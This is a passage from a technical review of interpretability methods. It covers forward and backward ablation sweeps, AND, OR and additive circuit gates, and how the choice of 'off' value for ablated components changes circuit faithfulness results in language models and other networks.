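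Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads. Removing them in order of estimated effect, largest first, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25% after 125 heads and to zero after 800. Those 125 heads are jointly necessary for accuracy of at least 25%, but this result does not show that any one of them is necessary. In all 17 models, removing heads in this order did more damage than removing them at random, which is good evidence that the ranking puts heads whose removal is harmful early.

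The fall to zero suggests that the ablation removed more than the pattern, possibly including the model's ability to answer with one of the four options. A model that had lost only the pattern and still guessed among the options would be right about 25% of the time. Pinier and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right word had the highest score in the entire vocabulary, so a model that favored words outside the options could score zero.

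The random orders also matched the number of heads removed but not their layers, which may matter a great deal. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that ranked highest for attention to the item that differs lowered accuracy by only 8 points. But in a separate test, removing just 130 heads with this attention profile, chosen from roughly the same layers as the heads that attend to repeated items, lowered accuracy by 15 points. The small effect of removing the 800 heads therefore doesn't show that heads with this profile can be removed harmlessly from any layer.

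Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, ranked heads without ablating them first. They recorded the size of each head's output while a model solved maths problems, then analysed how these sizes changed together over time in pairs of heads. Heads scored high for "composition" when a pair carried information that neither carried alone, and high for "preservation" when both carried the same information. They then removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in three orders, leaving the first and last layers intact, and tested the model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

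Accuracy fell most when composition heads were switched off first, less when the order was random, and least when preservation heads were switched off first. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trend in four other models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. They plot the curves but do not state the step size or the accuracy values, so the results rank the three orders but do not show how many heads the behaviour needs.

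The preservation-first sweep is also evidence about sufficiency. It removes the composition heads last, so it is equivalent to a forward sweep that adds them first, with the outer layers always on. Accuracy falls more slowly in this sweep, so the composition heads retain more of it than an equal number of preservation heads. Neither sweep shows that the composition heads are specific to reasoning. They are concentrated in the middle layers, and the researchers tested the sweeps only on maths. Since a solution takes many tokens, even mild damage to the model's general ability could make the final number wrong.

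*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a vision model that fills in hidden parts of images. When two visible line segments are aligned, the model tends to draw the missing piece between them. The researchers ranked the 128 attention heads in the decoder, the part that produces the missing pixels, by swapping activations between aligned and misaligned images. They used 24 examples for the ranking and 40 new ones for the sweep.

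The intact model had a reconstruction error of 55.96 thousandths. The error rose to 60.37 with one head removed, 70.15 with four, 74.41 with eight, 77.34 with 16, 79.02 with 24 and 80.68 with 32. The intact model's error on misaligned images was 81.69, so removing 32 heads, a quarter of the total, eliminated almost all the advantage that alignment gives. Removing the first four caused more than half of the increase.

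Because the heads were ranked and tested on different examples, this is good evidence that the top heads are jointly important for completing lines. The evidence for the ranking is weaker, because Li and colleagues don't report results for random orders on this task. They tested 20 random orders on a different task, completing the edges of illusory squares, but used the same images to rank the heads and to test them. A model that could no longer draw anything sharply might also score as badly as one that had lost only the ability to complete lines, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ablations may have damaged reconstruction in general.

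### Ruling out general damage

Any behaviour fails if an experimenter breaks enough of the network. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, give an example from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed about five to ten heads that they had linked to reasoning, and the model's score on AMC, a maths competition, fell from 66.2% to 59.0%. When they instead removed heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the score fell to zero on AMC and all three other benchmarks.

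Removing the trivia heads caused the largest drop in the model's competition maths score, probably because it left the model unable to produce usable answers to anything. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence that these heads are the model's most important components for competition maths. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the same type, removing trivia heads lowered the AMC score only from 81.9% to 79.5%.

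A specificity test measures the effect of the same ablation on tasks that should not depend on the removed components. If the model fails those tasks too, the components may be a bottleneck that many computations pass through. *The Neuroscience Lens* compares a bottleneck to a factory's power line, because cutting the line stops production but does not show how the factory makes anything.

Unchanged performance on unrelated tasks means little unless removing other heads can impair those tasks. Pinier and colleagues checked this with eight tasks, including retrieval, prose and pattern completion. Removing the heads that attend to the item that differs did less harm than removing random heads on seven tasks, and on prose the harm was within the range for random removal. However, removing heads ranked by their importance to a given task sharply impaired that task, so the tasks could detect damage.

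Suppose that removing one set of heads lowers a grammar score from 90 to 40 but an arithmetic score only from 90 to 85. Grammar might depend specifically on those heads, or arithmetic might be more robust to damage in general. Now suppose that removing a different set lowers arithmetic to 40 and grammar only to 85. Greater robustness can't explain both results, because arithmetic would have to be more robust than grammar in the first case and less robust in the second. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Tim Shallice formalised its logic in 1988. With more than two tasks, researchers can make a grid showing how removing each task's components affects every task.

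The comparison still requires scores that measure damage to both abilities fairly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated one head or sublayer at a time in language models and compared the damage to comprehension and production. It controlled for severity by measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities overall. Even so, it withdrew its index of which ability each ablation affected more, because the index had no well-defined scale. It also withdrew a statistic linking the two kinds of damage, because a term shared by both scores could explain the link.

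Han and colleagues reported the most extensive double dissociation so far, testing 46 tasks in six language models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered input, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. The tasks covered language and three kinds of reasoning. Average accuracy before ablation was similar across these four domains, between 81% and 85%, so it is less likely that one domain looked fragile only because its tasks were harder.

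| Neurons important for | Accuracy loss on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (maths, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

General damage cannot easily explain this pattern, since removing each group of neurons mainly harmed performance in that group's own domain. The models' written answers support this. The models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly without the language neurons, and they drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences without the physical-reasoning neurons. The evidence is strongest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where even the loss within the domain was small. Han and colleagues removed each group of neurons all at once, so their results do not show that any single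 neuron is necessary.

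## The case for running both sweeps: AND, OR and additive combinations

In the toy network, removing single components from the full set identifies only A, B and E. It misses C and D because either can substitute for the other. Adding single components to the empty set identifies only C, D and E, because A and B contribute to the score only together. Each starting point therefore hides one kind of combination, which is the main argument for running both sweeps.

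### Two components feeding a third

Heimersheim and Nanda make the argument with a three-component circuit inside a larger network. X and Y feed into Z, and only Z connects to the output. In one version Z is active only if X and Y are both active (an AND gate), and in the other it is active if either one is (an OR gate). The table shows which components have an effect when an experimenter tests them one at a time.

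| Circuit | Noising it breaks the behaviour | Denoising it restores the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Z = X AND Y | X, Y, Z | Z |
| Z = X OR Y | Z | X, Y, Z |

Restoring X in the AND circuit doesn't change the output because Y still has its altered value, and disrupting X in the OR circuit doesn't change it because Y still has its normal value. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where components work in series, such as when one head uses an earlier head's output, and OR structures where they work in parallel, such as a head and its backup.

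The OR result depends on Z being able to respond to its inputs, as it is in denoising. In a forward sweep from the empty set, Z stays off until the sweep reaches it, so switching on X alone does nothing in either circuit. To find parallel components with a forward sweep, an experimenter has to first switch on the later components that read from them, or keep those later components on throughout. The toy network doesn't have this problem because its scoring rule is always active.

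### Three kinds of gate

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn this example into a general scheme. They work with connections, each of which runs from a sender to a receiver, and define three gates by how a receiver r combines its senders s₁, s₂ and so on:

```
AND:    r = s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ …    (active only if all senders are)
OR:     r = s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ …    (active if at least one sender is)
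ADDER:  r = s₁ + s₂ + …    (each sender contributes separately)
```

They also build each gate from ordinary transformer parts. Two attention heads each output a constant, and an MLP receives their sum, x. The MLP uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER, where the second outputs 1.5.

| Gate | MLP output | Neither head on | First only | Second only | Both on |
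|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Their first corollary follows from the table. When both heads are on, turning either off lowers the output of AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, so noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates. When both are off, turning either on raises the output of OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates, so denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates.

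How much of an OR gate a method finds depends on whether it restores each component before testing the next. A greedy search from the full network removes the gate's first head. This changes nothing, so the search leaves that head off. Only the second head is now on, so removing it causes a drop and the search keeps it. The search therefore finds one head, and the order of testing determines which. A learned mask, which gradient descent adjusts to keep the behaviour with few connections, also keeps one head, because the second adds size without improving the output. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients find neither head, because they evaluate each one with the other on.

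In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) had already tested the OR case in an appendix, using a similar one-layer transformer and setting ablated activations to zero. Their own algorithm, which prunes connections one at a time, recovered one of the two heads. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask, recovered one head and several unnecessary nodes. Head Importance Score for Pruning, which ranks components by gradients, recovered neither head but included the input node, which plays no part in the gate. Conmy and colleagues thought the problem had many easy fixes, but they prioritized explaining real language models, where it is less clear which fixes would help.

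### Separating the gates

Chen and colleagues run a circuit search in each direction and compare the results:

- Connections in the noising circuit only are AND connections.
- Connections in the denoising circuit only are OR connections.
- Connections in both circuits are ADDER connections.

The comparison correctly labels A and B as AND, C and D as OR, and E as ADDER when applied to the toy network's single removals and additions.

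The labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict. Suppose the removal test keeps every component with an effect of at least 2 points, but the addition test requires at least 3. E then appears only in the first result and looks like part of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 connections, and scored how far the labelled connections departed from the expected behaviour of AND and OR gates. They mislabelled ADDER connections as AND when the denoising circuit was small and as OR when it was large. The errors were acceptable when the two circuits were about the same size, so they matched the sizes in their other experiments.

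If the two circuits are matched in size, removing their shared connections leaves remainders of equal size, so any network would appear to have as many AND connections as OR connections. Greedy search yielded nearly equal numbers of all three types in GPT-2 Small, but the balance between AND and OR may partly reflect this matching.

The scheme also depends on every circuit being a combination of the three gates. Chen and colleagues state this, but their definitions don't establish it. For example, a receiver might be active when at least two of its three senders are. Removing any one sender leaves two, and restoring any one provides only one, so testing single senders from either end finds nothing. A greedy search that leaves harmless changes in place would find the last two senders it tested. If both searches used the same order, they would find the same two, and the comparison would label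 them ADDER even though neither can contribute by itself.

### Results in GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues tested their method on three tasks: the "Mary and John" prompt, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". On the first task, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections changed the probabilities about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed them much more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect.

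The OR result is weak evidence because the test is nearly the same as the one that produced the labels. A connection gets the OR label only if it did not appear important under noising. Comparing one removal with two is more informative for AND and ADDER, since the labels did not depend on removing pairs.

They then searched for circuits using both directions at once. For greedy search, this meant adding the noising and denoising effects of each connection before deciding whether to prune it. At six sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for the gradient method, the one that finds no OR connections from noising alone. When they kept only the circuit, the combined and noising versions performed about equally well and the denoising version did worse. With the gradient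 method, however, the combined version was clearly better than the noising one.

The combined search also gave more consistent results. For each method, Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between each pair. On the "Mary and John" task, the average difference was lower for the combined search, as the table shows.

| Connections in the circuit | Greedy search | Gradient estimate | Learned mask |
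|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

This fits the theory, because a noising search that keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate should give different circuits on different runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth down the columns to larger circuits having more OR gates. But the reductions stay at about 2% to 3% of the circuit's size for greedy search and 8% to 10% for the learned mask, so size alone could explain most of the growth.

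The gates also matched earlier findings about the heads' functions. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that attends to the previous token. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. ADDER gates contributed most to the output and tended to combine early and late layers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than existing ones.

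### How sufficient and jointly necessary sets limit each other

The two sweeps produce related lists of important components. If switching a component on never lowers the score, so that v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever T contains all of S, then any jointly necessary set R shares at least one member with every sufficient set S.

To see why, suppose R and S had no member in common. All of S would still be on after the removal of R, so v(N − R) would be at least v(S), which is at least θ. This contradicts the joint necessity of R, which requires v(N − R) to be below θ. The converse holds even if v is not monotone. If R shares a member with every sufficient set, the components outside R cannot form a sufficient set, so R is jointly necessary.

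A sufficient set is minimal if leaving out any member makes it insufficient, and minimal jointly necessary sets are defined the same way. If all the minimal sufficient sets are known, one can find the minimal jointly necessary sets by taking at least one member from each sufficient set and discarding any that aren't needed. The toy network gives different answers at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal jointly necessary sets |
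|---|---|---|
| 10 | {A, B, C, E}, {A, B, D, E} | {A}, {B}, {E}, {C, D} |
| Any score above 0 | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | {A, C, D, E}, {B, C, D, E} |

At a threshold of 10, A, B and E belong to both sufficient sets, so removing any one of them breaks the behaviour. C and D belong to one set each, so if A, B and E stay in place, breaking the behaviour requires removing both C and D. If any score above 0 counts as success, C, D or E is sufficient alone, and so is the pair A and B. Reducing the score to 0 requires removing C, D, E and either A or B. No single component is necessary at this threshold, so "sufficient" and "necessary" results from two sweeps are comparable only if both sweeps use the same threshold.

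The rule that a sufficient set and a jointly necessary set must share a member can fail when one component suppresses another. Suppose P adds 10 points to the score, F cancels them, and G stops F from doing so. With all three on, the score is 10. The set {P} is sufficient because P alone also scores 10, and {G} is jointly necessary because removing G leaves P and F, which score 0.

If a forward and a backward sweep with the same conditions produce sets that don't overlap, switching on some component must lower the score in at least one case. This check only works if the sweeps use different orders, because two sweeps that begin with the same component will both include it.

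### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used ideas from both directions to evaluate their circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small. They judge a circuit S by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: v(S) is close to v(N).
- Completeness: v(S − K) is close to v(N − K) for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component c in the circuit, there is a subset K of the other members such that removing c after K changes the circuit's score substantially.

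The last step of a forward sweep through a circuit's members measures the circuit's faithfulness. For the circuit to be complete, two backward sweeps through its members, one with the rest of the network on and one with it off, must give similar scores at every step, whatever the order. For it to be minimal, each member must change the score at some step of some sweep through the circuit with the rest of the network off.

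The toy circuit {A, B, C, E} is faithful, since it scores 10, but incomplete. Removing C lowers the circuit's score to 6, while the full network still scores 10 without C because D is on. Adding D makes the circuit complete. D meets the minimality criterion because removing it after C lowers the score from 10 to 6. A circuit can therefore be minimal in this sense without being the smallest one that performs the task.

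Testing completeness fully is rarely practical, since a circuit of 20 heads has more than a million subsets. According to Chen and colleagues, some researchers consider small samples of subsets unreliable and instead remove the whole circuit from the network. A larger loss of performance then means a more complete circuit. Chen and colleagues adopt this version, and it leads to their second corollary:

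- The smallest set with the best faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER connection and one connection from each OR gate.
- The smallest set with the best completeness contains every OR and ADDER connection and one connection from each AND gate.

In the toy network, the first rule gives the minimal sufficient sets at a threshold of 10, and the second gives the minimal jointly necessary sets for any score above 0. The second rule also shows that the simpler test has changed what "complete" means, since a complete circuit can now omit a component that the behaviour needs. Removing {A, C, D, E} brings the network's score to 0, so the set passes the simpler test. But it fails the original criterion because it lacks B. When C is removed from both, the set scores 6 and the full network scores 10.

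### The syllogism circuit

Kim and colleagues tested their GPT-2 Medium circuit in both directions, using 90 examples of each type of syllogism. With letters, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", ablating the circuit's heads steadily reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Adding them back while the other heads stayed at their averages restored it completely, assuming the experiment followed the written description and not the misprinted formula. The result also held when they replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All … are" to "Each … is". Because the MLPs stayed on throughout, the circuit is sufficient only in combination with them.

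With real words, the circuit was necessary and largely sufficient when the premises were true. When they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", ablating the circuit still harmed performance, but the circuit alone could not restore it. A backward test alone would not have shown this difference.

A circuit that is necessary but not sufficient, like {A, B} in the toy network at a threshold of 8, must be missing something. Kim and colleagues suspect that other heads add knowledge about the words. Their evidence comes from changing the subject of the syllogism, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. The average logit difference hardly changed with letters but fell by 0.66 with words, although the effect varied widely between examples.

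They also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without extra assumptions. It was necessary for ten and sufficient for five of those ten. The five included all four forms on which the model scored at least 60%. On the fifth, the model was right only 43% of the time, so the circuit reproduced a poor performance. Their looser definition of necessity may explain some of the difference between ten and five.

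### The animacy circuits

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026) gave four models pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. It ranked the models' connections by a gradient-based estimate, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. It also compared the damage from removing the top 20 connections with the damage from removing other groups of 20.

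| Model | Connections in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The sufficient circuits were between 60 and 840 times larger than the sets whose removal destroyed the behaviour. Qwen's circuit contains more than 12,000 connections, although this is only 1.74% of the model's total, compared with 7% to 13% in the other models. A few connections can carry information that thousands of others must then turn into an answer. The highest-ranked connections included the one from the input to the first MLP, and the verb's representation already distinguished the two kinds of prompt before the first layer.

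General damage is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the ablated connections received their values from the other prompt in the pair, which differs only in its verb. A faithfulness near 0 therefore means that the model responded as if it had been given the other verb. The 20 connections are jointly necessary at any threshold above the values in the third column.

The researchers also searched for a backup circuit after removing the top 20 connections. The best one reached a faithfulness of only 0.016 to 0.056, which they took as further support for necessity. But this adds little to the ablation result, because the remaining connections together had already scored between 0.014 and 0.056. A subset of them could do much better only by leaving out suppressors.

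### What running both sweeps adds to a claim of necessity

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Ablation and patching provide evidence about interventions. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, researchers know the effect of that ablation on the prompts they tested, but they have not yet shown that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit or that the result will hold for new prompts.

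The same argument applies to necessity. A claim that the model "needs" a component usually means more than that one way of ablating it lowered an average score. Running both sweeps helps by ruling out some alternative explanations, such as that C and D do nothing in the toy network.

Many alternative explanations remain, however, because two sweeps of five components in the order A, B, C, D, E, one from each end, measure only 10 of the 32 possible sets. Suppose D could replace C in the toy network only when E was also on. Both curves would stay the same, but {A, B, D} would score 4 instead of 8 and would no longer be sufficient at a threshold of 8. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a group of explanations that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. The second sweep makes this class smaller but doesn't reduce it to one explanation.

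Averaging over prompts can also make two components look additive when they aren't. Suppose a model relies only on X for half of its prompts and only on Y for the other half, and scores 10 on a prompt when the component it relies on is working and 0 otherwise. The average is 5 with only one component on and 10 with both, which looks like an ADDER gate. But for any given prompt, one component is necessary and the other is irrelevant. Both sweeps are misleading in the same way because both use the average.

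Researchers can address this by examining prompts separately. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further controlled evidence, but a neural network, unlike most systems scientists study, lets an experimenter rerun the same prompt with a component off. The result answers the counterfactual question for that prompt and that ablation.

Repeating a sweep or adding a second one doesn't show what will happen on untested prompts. The syllogism circuit passed both tests on prompts that used letters but was insufficient when the premises were false.

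## What value an "off" component should take

Two researchers can run the same sweep with the same order and metric and reach opposite conclusions because they gave the "off" components different values. This problem didn't arise in the toy network because its rule depends only on which components are on. In a real network, later layers still receive the output of an ablated component, so the off-value affects what those layers compute.

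### Four off-values

Let c(x) be the output of component c on input x, M(x) the full model's prediction, and M(x; c = a) its prediction when c is fixed at a. The four main off-values are:

```
Zero:      0
Mean:      E[c(X)]
Resample:  c(x′), where x′ is another input
Optimal:   a*, the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X; c = a), M(X))]
```

E is an average over a chosen set of inputs, and L is a loss that grows as the two predictions differ more. Resample ablation either picks x′ at random or uses an input paired with the original, such as the same sentence with different names. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the fourth value, the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's.

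An invented example shows how far these values can differ. A component outputs 0 on the half of prompts whose correct answer is "left" and 10 on the half whose correct answer is "right". Later layers answer "left" with certainty if the value is below 2 and "right" with certainty if it is above 2. At exactly 2, they give each answer a probability of one half.

| Off-value | Model's answer | Average probability of the right answer | Prompts with a certain but wrong answer |
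|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0 | always "left" | 50% | 50% |
| Mean: 5 | always "right" | 50% | 50% |
| Resample from a random prompt: 0 or 10 | either, at random | 50% | 50% |
| Resample from a prompt of the other kind | always the wrong one | 0% | 100% |
| Optimal: 2 | undecided | 50% | 0% |

A model that has lost the component's information should be undecided, and here only the optimal value leaves it undecided. The other values give the later layers false information. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". They want to measure deletion alone, because spoofing is damage caused by the replacement value.

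### What each value leaves in the network

Zero ablation suits studying how a network produces a behaviour from scratch. It removes everything a component contributes, including signals that are the same on every input, and it requires no reference dataset. Zero is also a natural "no information" value in a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. However, Li and Janson expect dropout to make components duplicate one another's functions, so a behaviour becomes harder to locate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral in a network trained without dropout.

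Mean ablation removes what varies across the chosen inputs and keeps what they share. If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is also the optimal constant. Real networks are far from linear, though, and the mean may be a value the component never produces. In the example, the mean is 5, which later layers treat as a clear sign of "right".

Resample ablation uses only replacement values that the component actually produces. A well-chosen pair of prompts can also isolate a single difference, as in the animacy experiments, where only the verb changed. However, the replacement pushes the model toward the other prompt's answer, and suitable pairs may be hard to construct for broad behaviours.

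Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the right value depends on the research question. In the "Mary and John" task, a model has to work out that the next word is a name and then pick the right name. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the first step should use zeros, while one interested only in the second should use means over similar sentences with other names, because those means still carry the information that a name comes next. The choice of dataset also matters, since a mean over general web text would contain little of that information.

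They demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer whose weights other researchers had compiled from a program, so the right circuit is known. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, carries only the positions of the characters. The circuit needs this connection if "off" means zeroing, which destroys the positions, but not if it means resampling, which leaves them intact because they are the same in every prompt.

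Conmy and colleagues judged three search algorithms against the circuit needed when "off" components are set to zero, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms with the circuit needed when "off" components take resampled values, and changed two of the algorithms to work on connections instead of components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

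### Why the choice matters more in a forward sweep

The score with every component off, v(∅), depends almost entirely on the off-value, which has no effect on the intact network's score, v(N). Because faithfulness subtracts v(∅), the off-value also sets the score that counts as zero faithfulness. After one step, a backward sweep of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads has one head at its off-value, while a forward sweep has 383. If each replacement disturbed later layers by an equal amount in a random direction, the total disturbance would be about 20 times larger in the forward sweep (roughly the square root of 383), or 383 times larger if all the disturbances pointed the same way.

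The results in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) fit this reasoning. The paper tested circuits with paired resampling, then repeated some tests with means. Among the circuits for completing Python documentation, a 64-connection circuit in one model and a 512-connection circuit in another scored 0.00 with means, but a 512-connection circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. In unmodified models, the circuits that still worked after the off-value changed generally kept most of the network on.

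In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) switched off randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% and recorded how often each model's top prediction was right after each step. They tried replacing the neurons' values with zeros, means, resampled values and each neuron's "peak", its most common value. With no neurons switched off, OPT 1.3B was right 55.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 60.1%.

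| Off-value | OPT, 50% off | OPT, 90% off | Mistral, 50% off | Mistral, 90% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 44.5% | 12.8% | 51.3% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 12.6% | 49.7% | 10.8% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 11.1% | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| Resample (three versions) | 26.0–29.9% | 5.6–7.4% | 17.9–27.0% | 1.0–7.4% |

The first three values gave similar results because most of these neurons vary symmetrically around zero. Resampling did worst, but its replacements came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which are poor substitutes for a paired prompt. With 90% of the neurons off, every version is close to failure, so the gaps are smaller in percentage points but larger in relative terms. Mistral's best score is about three times its worst with half the neurons off and about 11 times with 90% off.

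### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their "Mary and John" circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit with small changes to the method.

The largest change came from ablating connections instead of components. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating heads. If only the heads outside the circuit are ablated, every connection between the heads inside it stays on, including those that aren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues also ablated those extra connections, the typical score rose well above 100%, to nearly 150%. So the extra connections must have lowered the score on balance, and the circuit that Wang and colleagues described is less faithful than the one they tested.

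*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found an even larger gap in the opposite direction. Circuits in models of at least 410 million parameters kept 35% to 90% accuracy under zero ablation of whole components, but at most 0.5% under zero ablation of individual connections.

Using resampled values instead of means as the off-value lowered the score of the "Mary and John" circuit, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads, not for connections. Averaging over more prompts raised the score, which is consistent with the first result because resampling is mean ablation with a sample of one. A mean over a few prompts still reflects their particular names, which can push the model toward a wrong answer.

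The way researchers average over prompts also changes the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Researchers could instead take a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The first method gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. The second gives the average of 75% and 150%, or 112.5%.

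Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's outputs for the two names are nearly equal, making the score's denominator close to zero. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while matching the model on few individual prompts.

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model. When its discoverers ablated heads using resampled values, it chose the right variable name 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much better with means than with resampled values.

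The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With every component set to its mean, the model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. With values resampled from an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, and neither was the circuit on its own. Removing the circuit from the full model destroyed performance with either off-value. The choice of off-value therefore determined the result of the sufficiency test but not the necessity test.

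Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. A circuit with a faithfulness of 95% in one paper therefore isn't necessarily better than a circuit with 87% in another.

### Twelve neurons and ten capitals

The capital-questions experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* shows what different off-values remove from a small group of neurons. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The metric was the answer margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. The study selected 12 neurons in two layers, mainly by how much setting them to zero reduced the margin.

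Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effect also held for rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the model uses these neurons to answer questions about capitals.

The study then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct answer letter. Using the neurons' average values over the other questions made no difference either.

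The neurons' activations explain the disagreement. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average over the other questions by only 0.12. Each activation is roughly a large constant plus a small part that varies with the question. Zeroing an activation removes both parts, while substituting its value from another question changes only the small part. The model's answer depends on the constant, but the constant is the same whether the capital is Paris or Stockholm. The strongest neuron was the same for all ten questions and remained the strongest when the options swapped places.

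Both results are correct, but they support different claims. The model needs a steady signal from these neurons to answer with its normal margin, but there is no evidence that they hold information about a particular capital. The signal might relate to the format of the question, although the experiment did not test this. Selecting neurons by the effect of zeroing them also favours those with a large steady signal. The result doesn't generalise to all neurons, since substituting values from other prompts did substantial damage in the same paper's two-hop experiment.

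In a sweep, these neurons would rank high under zero ablation and near the bottom under mean ablation. A forward sweep that uses means would also include their constant contribution from the start, when all of them are counted as off. That is acceptable if the question is how the model chooses between capitals, because the constant is the same whichever capital is right.

### When replacement values leak the answer

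An off-value can also contain information about the particular input. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found a clear case in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has 604 adjustable connections between cell types, and a decoder estimates the direction of motion from some of the cells.

Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the behaviour with all the others ablated. A greedy search added one connection at a time. A set had to match the full model on at least six of eight clips of moving stripes. To match on a clip, its estimated direction had to be within 45 degrees of the full model's, its response strength within a factor of two, and its overall activity within limits.

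With zeros as the off-value, no greedy search passed within 60 connections in any of ten trained versions of the model. When Dhawan instead added connections in order of their individual effects, the sets needed a median of 320 connections to pass.

The second off-value was each connection's average current over time, recorded while the intact model processed the same clip. The search now passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of only 4.5 connections. But just three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the decoder, so the connections left on in the other 13 could not have carried information from the eye to the output.

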